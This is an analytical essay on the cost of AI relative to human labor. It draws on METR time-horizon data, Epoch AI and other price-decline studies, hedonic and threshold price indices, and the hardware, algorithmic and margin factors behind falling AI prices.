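To forecast when AI will become cheaper than human labor on tasks it is only beginning to manage, we need to know what AI costs at the limit of its ability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures that limit with the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% success rate on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks, the time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours.

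Ord estimated the hourly cost of this work from a 2025 METR chart that shows the time horizon each model reaches at each level of spending. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives the hourly cost. If a model needs $240 to reach a two-hour horizon, for example, its hourly cost is $120. METR's total spending is unsuitable here because METR keeps running a model until more computing stops helping, and often well beyond that point.

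The hourly cost varies along each model's curve. At first, extra spending buys a more than proportional increase in the time horizon, and then the returns diminish. In between is the point where the hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls the sweet spot. These are some of the results:

| Worker | Where on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
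| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

By this calculation, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

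Ord cautions that the chart covers few models and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one, o1. The true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower. Since these two models account for much of the upward trend, correcting their costs might remove a good part of it.

### What individual runs cost

METR also publishes data on individual runs, which lead to a very different answer. When a leading model succeeds on a task close to its own time horizon, its cost, estimated from the number of tokens, is typically about 3% of what a person would cost for the same task. This ratio shows no upward trend from one generation of models to the next, though the data predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

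GPT-5's median successful run on a task of one to two hours cost $1.29. On METR's chart, however, GPT-5 reaches a time horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task, because the budget is a limit that applies to every task, including much longer ones.

Suppose a model spends $1 for each hour a task would take a human. METR estimates the model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of all lengths. If the model sometimes succeeds on eight-hour tasks, those successes raise the estimate, but only if the budget is at least $8 per task. Suppose the model therefore needs an $8 limit to reach its full horizon of two hours. Dividing $8, the cost of an eight-hour task, by the two-hour horizon gives $4 per hour of human work, even though the model never spends more than $1 per hour on any task it solves.

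Across several models, dividing the required budget by the time horizon gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could also create a false trend or hide a real one. Ord's figures are therefore weak evidence about how high hourly costs are and whether they are rising or falling.

The 3% figure is also biased because it includes only successes. Among tasks that take a person two hours, a model probably succeeds more often on those that are easier for it, which tend to need fewer tokens.

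We can test how much this matters by adding the failed runs. The ratios go up for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had high costs on tasks they failed, but they hardly change for most other models, and there is still no upward trend. The ratios are also well below 1 on shorter tasks, where the model succeeds 80% of the time and the selection effect is weaker.

The time horizon in METR's data still doubles about every three months if a run counts as a success only when it costs less than a set fraction of the human cost, with that fraction anywhere from a quarter to one thirty-second. So most of the progress would have happened even if nobody had been willing to spend more than about 3% of the human cost on a task.

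The run data are therefore a better guide to the cost of an attempt than Ord's hourly rates. For most runs, however, METR recorded only the total number of tokens, so the estimate assumes an even split between input and output. The estimate came close on the few tasks where METR had recorded the exact cost.

Failed attempts raise the cost of using AI above the 3% ratio per attempt. At the time horizon, half the attempts fail. If a person then does those tasks, the average total is 3% + 50% = 53% of the human cost before any checking. Using AI is still cheaper as long as checking each attempt takes less than 47% of the time a person would need to do the task.

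METR's tasks also have clear success criteria, and most are about software. In Epoch AI's tests, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. The 3% figure is a reasonable starting point for a programming task with a precise description, but far too optimistic for designing a chart in a house style.

### Longer tasks or more computing

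If AI's cost on the hardest tasks is rising only because those tasks are getting longer, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. The ratio rises if AI is using more computing for each hour of human work it replaces.

Suppose last year's best model did one-hour tasks for $3 each, and a person costs $100 an hour. If this year's best model does ten-hour tasks for $30 each, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is still 3%. If it does them for $300 each, the ratio has risen to 30%, and another tenfold rise in the ratio would make AI three times as expensive as a person. Progress that depends on a rising ratio stops once AI costs as much as people do, unless prices fall first.

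METR's run data suggest that recent gains on software tasks came mostly from AI completing longer tasks at a steady ratio of AI cost to human cost. The same benchmark questions, by contrast, would take a person about as long now as a year ago. The 3- to 18-fold annual rise in frontier cost that Gundlach and colleagues measured on benchmarks must therefore come from more computing per hour of human work or a higher price per unit of computing.

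If the 3% ratio began to rise at those rates, it would reach 1, the crossover point, in a little over three years at the slow rate and in about 15 months at the fast rate. METR's run data show no sign of this, but it could happen if developers could make further progress only by spending much more on each task.

Both patterns can hold at once because a firm can spend much less than a record score costs. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of nine benchmarks, in November 2026, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That much money would pay for 27 minutes of the $60-an-hour worker's time. The model also produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor.

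A firm shouldn't pay for the strongest model's reasoning on a 15-minute task, and a cheaper model will often be good enough. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". A forecast that uses the strongest model's cost for every task would therefore be too late in predicting when AI becomes cheaper than human labor for many of them.

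### Does AI lose its advantage on longer tasks?

Stakenborg (2026) argues that the cost of AI agents grows faster than the cost of people as tasks get longer. If so, a ratio of AI cost to human cost measured on short tasks would be too low for long ones. The argument depends on how the risk of failure accumulates during a task.

Suppose each attempt costs 3% of what a human would cost, whatever the task's length, and the firm restarts the task after each failure until the agent succeeds. Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of success is then one half at its time horizon, one quarter at twice the horizon and one thirty-second at five times the horizon. Each additional horizon of task length doubles the expected number of attempts, and therefore the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

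The risk of failure might instead fall as the work goes on, perhaps because most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. On one such curve, the success rate is 1/(1 + n) for a task n times as long as the horizon. The rate is also one half at the horizon, but it falls much more slowly for longer tasks. The table compares the two cases using invented assumptions and does not account for checking.

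| Task length compared with the time horizon | Cost ratio if the hourly risk is constant | Cost ratio if the hourly risk falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same length | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 times | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 5 times | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 10 times | 31 | 0.33 |

The two cases would look nearly the same in tests on tasks at or below the time horizon, but at ten times the horizon their costs differ by a factor of more than 90. A forecaster therefore can't use the cost ratio from day-long projects to predict when AI will be cheaper at week-long ones without knowing how the failure rate changes with project length.

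A firm can avoid much of the increase by dividing the work into stages and checking each one before the next begins. After a failure, it then has to redo only one stage. If each stage is as long as the time horizon, the computing cost is 6% of the human price for a project of any length, even with a constant hourly risk of failure. However, the firm pays for more checks, and some work is hard to divide because nobody can tell until the end whether an early stage was right.

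Token use could also make long tasks more expensive, since agents reread their history at every step. If every step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total input. Discounts for repeated input and software that summarizes the history as it grows both reduce this effect.

In the METR data, successful runs on longer tasks have no higher ratios of AI to human cost than successful runs on shorter ones. This is weak evidence against the argument that the ratio rises with task length, because the long tasks a model completes are probably those that need unusually few tokens for their length.

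The Remote Labor Index gives a reason to doubt both columns of the table for work outside software. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates rose slightly as projects took people longer. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. For such varied work, the kind of task predicts the cost ratio more accurately than its length does, so a forecaster would do better to measure the ratio separately for each kind.

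## Measuring how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Published estimates of how much cheaper a fixed level of AI performance gets each year range from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 900. If the AI computing for a task now costs ten times as much as a person, it would match the person's cost in about 33 years at the lowest rate and in four months at the highest. The estimates use much the same public prices and benchmark scores, and they differ largely because researchers hold performance constant in different ways.

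A threshold method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score at each date. An index method averages price changes across the whole market. A matched-model index averages the price changes of individual products that stay the same. A hedonic index uses regression to estimate what a model of constant quality would cost each month, even as new models replace old ones.

### How the methods treat the same prices

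Suppose only two models are on sale in January. Model A scores 50% on a test and costs $4 per million tokens, while model B scores 70% and costs $16. In July both are still on sale at the same prices, and a new model, C, scores 70% and costs $4.

Under the threshold method, the price for a buyer who needs a score of 70% has fallen by 75%, from $16 to $4. A buyer who needs only 50% could already pay $4 in January, so the price at that threshold hasn't fallen.

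A matched-model index compares each model's price with that model's earlier price. The prices of A and B haven't changed, so the index stays flat. Model C has no January price, so it doesn't affect the index.

A hedonic index comes from a regression like this one:

log(price) = constant + gradient × score + month effect

The gradient measures how much more higher-scoring models cost. The change in the month effect is the change in price at constant quality, here a 33% fall. Part of that fall comes from the drop in the geometric average listing price from $8 to $6.35. The rest comes from the rise in the average score from 60% to 63%, since higher-scoring models cost more.

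This regression gives every model equal weight, even one that hardly anyone buys. Suppose A and B each had half the market in January, and by July C has 80% and A and B have 10% each. Weighting the models by use raises the hedonic estimate of the price decline to 62%.

| Method | Fall in price from January to July |
| --- | --- |
| Matched-model index | 0% |
| Hedonic index, all models counted equally | 33% |
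| Hedonic index, weighted by use | 62% |
| Threshold at a score of 70% | 75% |

All of these answers are valid. A firm that has to stay with model B saves nothing, while one that can switch to C saves 75%.

### The cheapest model that reaches a set score

Epoch AI published an influential set of threshold estimates in March 2025, covering six benchmarks. One of them was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, scores 33% on it, and these are the models that successively lowered the price of scoring at least that much:

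| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the logs of these prices and found that the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. Comparing only the first price with the last gives a factor of about 27, because the fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last. Nearly all the fall came in the first 14 months.

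Across all the thresholds, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The 900 comes from GPT-4o's score on the same exam. The price of matching that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, or about 60-fold in seven months. The trend line, based on only four models, gives a fall of roughly 900-fold when extended to a full year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

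These were prices per token, which became a worse measure of cost once reasoning models began to use many more tokens per question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. They fitted this equation separately to each of three benchmarks:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

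The logit of a score Y, ln(Y/(1 − Y)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a given score. A β₂ of −2 would mean that the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

This equation is a hedonic regression in form, but the main version excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. It therefore tracks the lowest price for a given score, much as a threshold method does. From April 2024 to November 2025, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the factor was nearly halved.

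Gundlach and colleagues had 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, but only 21 prices from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software tasks. The software estimate looks similar to the others but has a much wider margin of error.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting tokens and partly to having almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI. Their analysis also starts later, so it misses any unusually fast price falls when the technology was new. The measured rate also varies a good deal by benchmark. They note that Erol and colleagues, using the cost-of-pass, found that costs fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on another.

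Epoch AI revisited the topic in September 2026, this time measuring the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 47% each quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, so the cost falls by a factor of 13 annually. The annual factor was 7 to 10 for games of skill, such as chess, and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

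### The fall slows as a performance level ages

The factor of 13 is an average over levels of performance that AI reached at different times. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level falls by 66% a quarter at first, a rate that would make it 75 times cheaper if it lasted a year. Two years later, the price falls by only 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

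A forecast for a newly automated task should allow for this slowdown. If the quarterly fall in log price shrinks linearly between those two rates, the price drops about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Assuming a constant 13-fold annual drop would greatly underestimate the first year's decline and somewhat overestimate the second's.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling by a factor of 31 per year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 for the lowest. AI also reached the highest scores most recently, so it's hard to tell whether prices fall faster because a level is new or because it is difficult. If they fall faster because it is new, the price of a task that AI learned to do years ago should now be falling slowly, even if the task still takes a strong model.

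Because of the slowdown, an average rate also depends on the mix of levels in the sample. A study with many recent levels will find a faster fall in price than one with many old levels, even if both measure every price correctly.

### What indices of the whole market show

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) builds a hedonic price index from weekly data on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells models from nearly every major developer. The index weights each model by the tokens customers buy and holds constant the models' capability, speed and the amount of text they can take in. From February 2024 to October 2026, it fell by 71% a year, or a factor of 3.4.

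The list prices of individual models changed in only 3.5% of the weeks that the models were on sale. The matched-model index fell by 14% a year when all models counted equally, but rose by about 11% a year when weighted by use. The weighted index rose because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that later went up.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by 17% a year. This is less than 71% because customers used most of the gain to get better models rather than to lower their bills. These customers are mostly application developers who can switch models easily. Large companies with negotiated contracts aren't in the data, and they may switch more slowly.

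Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a much wider set of listings, with 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. No single benchmark covers all of these models, so Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. To make the scores comparable, Zhu estimated the difficulty of each benchmark, much as exam boards do when comparing students who sat different papers, and used ten older benchmarks to link the generations of models.

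From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

This fall came entirely from improvement in the models on sale, which contributed a drop of 0.58 a year in logs. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, for a net change of −0.51. Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

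After that the index stopped falling. Over the seven months from January to July 2026, it rose by 0.05 in logs, with an interval that allows for a fall of at most 17%. At Epoch AI's average rate, prices would have fallen by 78% in that time. This may be partly because extra capability now adds less to a model's price. Zhu's gradient dropped by almost half between the earliest and latest 13-month windows, so a given improvement in the models lowers the index by less than it used to.

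### A 725-fold fall in 18 months

Zhu's flat stretch ended just as one of the year's largest price cuts took effect. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by 80%, according to *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026). Epoch AI's most striking example ends with the same model.

In that example, Roodman and Bye compare the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond at two dates. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could do it for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 per question, which is 725 times cheaper when calculated from the unrounded costs.

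The starting model is probably o3-mini, a smaller model, rather than the full o3, which came out in April 2025. The date matches o3-mini's, and Zhu's data fit this because o3-mini first appears there in February 2025. If the 30 cents is the cost of running the full o3, the cost fell even faster, over about 15 months.

We can also check whether the final figure includes the July price cut. In *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, a discussion VeitB (2026) started on OpenAI's developer forum, another user listed the prices before and after the cut. Luna went from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Even if the input were free, $0.0004 would buy at most 67 output tokens, or about 50 words, at the old price and up to 333 tokens at the new one.

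A few hundred tokens is a more plausible amount for a hard science question, so Epoch AI probably used the new price. The timing also fits, because 30 July 2026 is one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025.

Since every component of Luna's price fell by a factor of five, the fall without the cut would have been 725/5, or 145-fold. The difference in the annual rate is large:

| Price of GPT-5.6 Luna | Total fall | Annual reduction factor |
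| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the cut | 145-fold | 28 |
| After the cut | 725-fold | 81 |

The straight-line slowdown described earlier gives a fall of about 136-fold over 18 months, so the example was close to Epoch AI's general trend until the price cut. Customers can use the lower price, but one company's decision accounts for about a quarter of the fall on a log scale and nearly triples the annual rate. A forecaster who extrapolates from the annual rate of 81 assumes that similar cuts will keep coming.

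OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). It does better on benchmarks than its predecessor, so if it needs no more tokens per question, the cost of scoring 75% has at least halved again in under two months.

### The estimates on one scale

The next table gives all the main estimates as annual reduction factors. The last column shows how long the price takes to fall tenfold. This is also the time until the crossover if AI now costs ten times as much as a person and computing is the only cost.

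| Study | What it measures | Period | Annual reduction factor | Annual fall | Time to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Cheapest model, per token | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 | 89% to 99.9% | 4 to 13 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, newly reached levels | 2023–2026 | 75 | 99% | 6 months |
| Roodman and Bye | The same, average | 2023–2026 | 13 | 92% | 11 months |
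| Roodman and Bye | The same, two years after a level is reached | 2023–2026 | 4.7 | 79% | 18 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Models on the cheap edge of the market, per benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 | 80% to 90% | 12 to 17 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedonic index weighted by use, per token | 2024–2026 | 3.4 | 71% | 22 months |
| Zhu | Hedonic index, per token | 2025–2026 | 1.7 | 40% | 4.5 years |
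| Zhang and colleagues | Matched-model index, unweighted | 2024–2026 | 1.2 | 14% | 15 years |
| Zhu | Matched-model index | 2025–2026 | 1.07 | 7% | 33 years |

### Why the estimates differ

The matched-model figures are low because AI developers mostly improve value for money by releasing new models, and a matched-model index leaves out the difference between a new model and the one it replaces. The gap between 1.7 and 13 is harder to explain.

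The choice between tracking the cheapest model and tracking the whole market can't explain most of the gap on its own. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is close to what the threshold studies do. The lowest price per token fell by 37% a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 57% a year for those above the 75th percentile. Those are factors of only 1.6 and 2.3.

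The number of tokens per task probably explains more of it. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI looks for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, while Zhu's main index uses only the price per token. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive than o4-mini's, but it was cheaper overall because it needed far fewer of them, a saving that an index of token prices can't reflect.

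Zhu built indices of the price per completed task, and they don't establish any decline after adjusting for quality. As Zhu points out, however, they can't be used to test Epoch AI's result. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026 to every earlier month. The indices also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data. If the price falls when a very cheap model comes out, an index that lacks most of those models will miss most of the fall. The price per task could therefore have fallen as fast as Epoch AI reports.

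The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included and how they are weighted. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of 7 per year when all models counted equally and by a factor of 22 when they were weighted by use. Both figures have wide margins of error and cover one marketplace in one year. Still, they suggest that quality-adjusted prices fell much faster among the models people were buying than among the thousands of listings in the full data.

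The estimated rate also depends on the period covered. Zhu's main estimate runs from January 2025 to July 2026, so it includes the flat first half of 2026 but misses the rapid falls of 2023 and 2024, and probably also the Luna cut at the very end of July. Starting one month later, in February 2025, lowers the estimated annual fall from 40% to 35%.

### When benchmark scores mislead

All of these methods rely on benchmark scores to hold quality constant. If a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. A cheap new model may then appear to match an expensive old one when it doesn't, which makes the price of a given level of performance seem to fall faster than it really does.

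Zhu tested nine of the ten linking benchmarks for signs of contamination. On six, scores varied with a model's release date in ways that its overall capability didn't explain, which is the pattern contamination would produce. Excluding these six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but the annual fall in the main index shrank from 40% to 29%, and the interval then included no fall. Under a method that treats the capability estimates as exact, the fall shrank from 59% to 32%.

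The ranking could stay the same while the rate changed so much because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are in quality. If a new model costs the same as an old one but is better, the drop in quality-adjusted price depends on how much better it is, which even a correct ranking doesn't show.

Contamination can distort a threshold estimate even more easily, because a single cheap model with an inflated score is enough to set the price. Luck has the same effect when there are many models to choose from. In Zhu's data, the number of models above the median capability of January 2025 rose from 14 at the start to 268 by July 2026. With that many candidates, the cheapest model to pass may well have a score that overstates its capability.

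Even without a leak, a developer can raise a model's benchmark score by optimizing the model for that kind of question. Gundlach and colleagues think this partly explains why prices fall faster among the cheapest models than across all models. Other developers may have been aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. A firm whose work resembles the benchmark will get the full saving, but for most firms, the cheapest model that passes the benchmark may fail on their own tasks.

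Because of these problems, the threshold estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. But the problems don't justify replacing 13 with 1.7, because Zhu's index leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, and contamination would make that index fall too fast as well.

### Choosing a rate for a forecast

Threshold estimates suit a firm that can use whichever model is cheapest on a task with a clearly correct answer. For such a firm, it is reasonable to expect the computing cost of an attempt to fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. The right factor also depends on how long AI has been able to do the task. If AI first met the standard in the past few months, the price may fall more than 13-fold over the next year. If AI met it two years ago, a factor of 4.7 is a better guide. Even that may be too high for easy tasks, since Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.7 for the lowest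 scores.

Some firms can't switch models so freely. A hospital that has spent months validating one model will pay roughly the same price per token until it validates another, so the matched-model rate applies in the meantime. When it switches, its costs drop all at once. If the market price of the same performance falls tenfold a year and the hospital switches every two years, it will be paying about 100 times the market price just before each switch. Its crossover will come when it switches models, possibly long after that of a competitor that switches every month.

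A use-weighted hedonic index, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, suits a forecast for a whole industry better because it reflects the mix of models that customers buy. Its annual factor of 3.4 comes from customers who can switch easily, so the true average for all firms could well be lower. Zhu's factor of 1.7 is a sensible slow case. The 17% annual fall in the average price paid helps predict what firms will spend per token, but not when the crossover will happen, because the tokens they buy keep getting better.

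No published rate fits open-ended work such as designing a building or drafting a research article. The benchmarks behind the threshold estimates consist of questions and games with definite right answers or scores, and Zhu's per-task results are too uncertain to supply a rate. A forecast for such work could assume that computing cost falls by a factor of 1.7 to 13 a year. If the cost must fall tenfold, the crossover is between 11 months and four and a half years away.

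A firm can narrow that range by running its own threshold study. It would keep a fixed set of past jobs, try new models on them every quarter, and record the lowest cost per accepted result. Jobs that were never published are unlikely to be in the training data, and they resemble the firm's work more closely than any benchmark does. The firm would need at least a year or two of results, because prices fall in jumps when new models come out. Two or three quarters could easily show no fall at all, or one far too fast to last.

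## What makes the price fall, and how far price reflects cost

A past rate of decline is a good guide to the future only if its causes continue. The computing price of one attempt at a task is the product of four things:

price of an attempt = tokens × computing per token × cost of computing × markup

The price of a task is the number of tokens used, times the computing per token, times the cost of each unit of computing, times the provider's markup. The markup is the price divided by what the provider spends on the computing needed to serve the customer. Because these four parts multiply, their annual reduction factors do too. Suppose that within a year models come to need half as many tokens, computing per token falls by a factor of 1.75, computing gets 1.3 times cheaper and the markup shrinks by a factor of 1.15. The price then falls by a factor of 2 × 1.75 × 1.3 × 1.15, or about 5.2.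 The four figures are invented, but their product is close to the decline Gundlach and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond. Splitting the decline this way lets a forecaster estimate how the price would change if one part fell more slowly or stopped falling.

### How each part gets cheaper

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To produce each token, chips fetch parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. In an analysis of prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues treat the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, as the main determinant of a model's running cost. Providers can therefore save money by using fewer parameters or by spending less on each one.

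In distillation, a developer has a large model write out its reasoning and answers for many problems, then trains a small model to imitate them. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters and does the job equally well, each token takes roughly a tenth of the computing.

Most of a mixture-of-experts model consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing 18-fold. The cost falls by less, because the provider still needs enough memory to hold all 671 billion. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, mixture-of-experts models tended to be the best value at high accuracy, while conventional models were still cheaper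 at the lowest accuracy.

Batching lets many customers share each fetch of the model's parameters. Suppose a fetch takes 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic for each customer's next token takes 0.1 milliseconds. Serving one customer then takes 10.1 milliseconds per token. Serving 100 customers together takes 20 milliseconds for 100 tokens, or 0.2 milliseconds per token, so the hardware cost per token falls about 50-fold. But each customer waits about twice as long for every token. This trade-off helps explain why Anthropic charges double for a faster version of the same model.

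In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the small model predicts four tokens and the first three are right, that pass yields four tokens instead of one, because the large model also supplies the correct fourth token. The method saves less when the chips are busy with large batches, since checking wrong predictions wastes computation.

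Developers can also train models to reason in fewer words. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the FrontierMath example, the price per output token roughly tripled, so the threefold saving, equivalent to about fivefold a year, came entirely from using 8.6 times fewer output tokens.

That comparison was between o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low effort. A stronger model can use fewer intermediate steps because it does more with each token, but it may need more parameters to do so. As Epoch AI points out, there can therefore be a tradeoff between shorter reasoning and smaller models. Anyone who projects an 8.6-fold fall in tokens and a separate fall in the price per token will probably count some savings twice.

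### Separating hardware, algorithms and margins

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the causes of the overall price decline. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. If so, the price trend for open models reflects better technology rather than thinner margins. Dividing that trend by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of algorithms, which here means every technical gain other than better chips.

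The next table shows those steps for GPQA Diamond and a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition. All figures are annual reduction factors.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Thinner margins (all models ÷ open models) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Algorithms (open models ÷ hardware) | 3.5 | 3.6 |

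Gundlach and colleagues themselves get 3.2 and 3.3 for algorithms, because they assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The estimate they cite, by Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, so the table uses the equivalent fall in costs, 23%. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the trends, since the 90% intervals for algorithms run from 1.7 to 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.5 to 8.7 on the AIME test.

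The result also depends on which models are counted, and the table covers only the best-value ones. With every open model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. This is probably because many developers had goals other than a cheap exam score, rather than because algorithms got slightly worse. The factor of 3.5 therefore applies only to buyers who pick the best-value model.

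The assumption that open models sell at cost is also questionable. When a reader challenged it in a discussion of the earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many providers consider speed when setting prices. They hope taking the lowest price for each model reduces the problem. Prices can also be too low to reflect cost, as the promotional launch price of DeepSeek's open model V4 Flash may have been.

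The margin factors are the least certain part of the split. Each is the ratio of two uncertain trends, so it also reflects differences between open and closed models other than margins. If closed developers found better techniques, for example, the savings would appear in the table as lower margins. There is some direct evidence of competition, though. Among closed models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, the price dropped suddenly, with no matching drop among open models.

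Du finds a break in the trend of token prices in May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Gundlach and colleagues use data starting in April 2024, so their margin factors include the start of a price war and would probably be too high for a calmer period.

The gain attributed to algorithms is whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so it includes better training data and any tuning of models to the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues compare their factor of about 3 a year with a study of energy efficiency by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain after allowing for hardware. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which works out to a factor of about 1.8 a year and is weak support for their estimate.

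The earlier analysis provides a better check. It compared what providers charged in mid-2025 for models of different ages, all running on current hardware, so it needed no adjustment for better chips. Its estimates of how fast prices fell ranged from a factor of 3 or 4 a year, using regression, to about 12 for the cheapest open models in each band of scores. These were prices per token, and input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. Reasoning models produce a lot of output, so their costs may have fallen more slowly.

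Du attributes even more of the decline to technology, about 104%, and −1% to chips, meaning that chips slightly raised the cost. But Du's model of production includes only equipment, labor, energy and technology, so any fall in markups is probably counted as technology, even though Du also credits competition with speeding up the decline after May 2024. Still, chips contributed far less than algorithms in both decompositions.

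A reasonable central assumption for a forecast is that algorithmic improvements cut the price by a factor of 3.5 a year and hardware improvements by 1.3, while margins stay constant. Together these cut the price by a factor of about 4.6 a year, which closes a tenfold gap in 18 months.

### Do posted prices track costs?

AI companies don't publish what each model costs to serve, but we can infer limits on that cost from their accounts. The best evidence is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before offering shares to the public, and in a November amendment.

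Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). At the end of that year, revenue covered only about 70% of those costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). By the second quarter of 2026, the cost had fallen to 48 cents per dollar of revenue. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $17 billion (Sacra, *Anthropic*).

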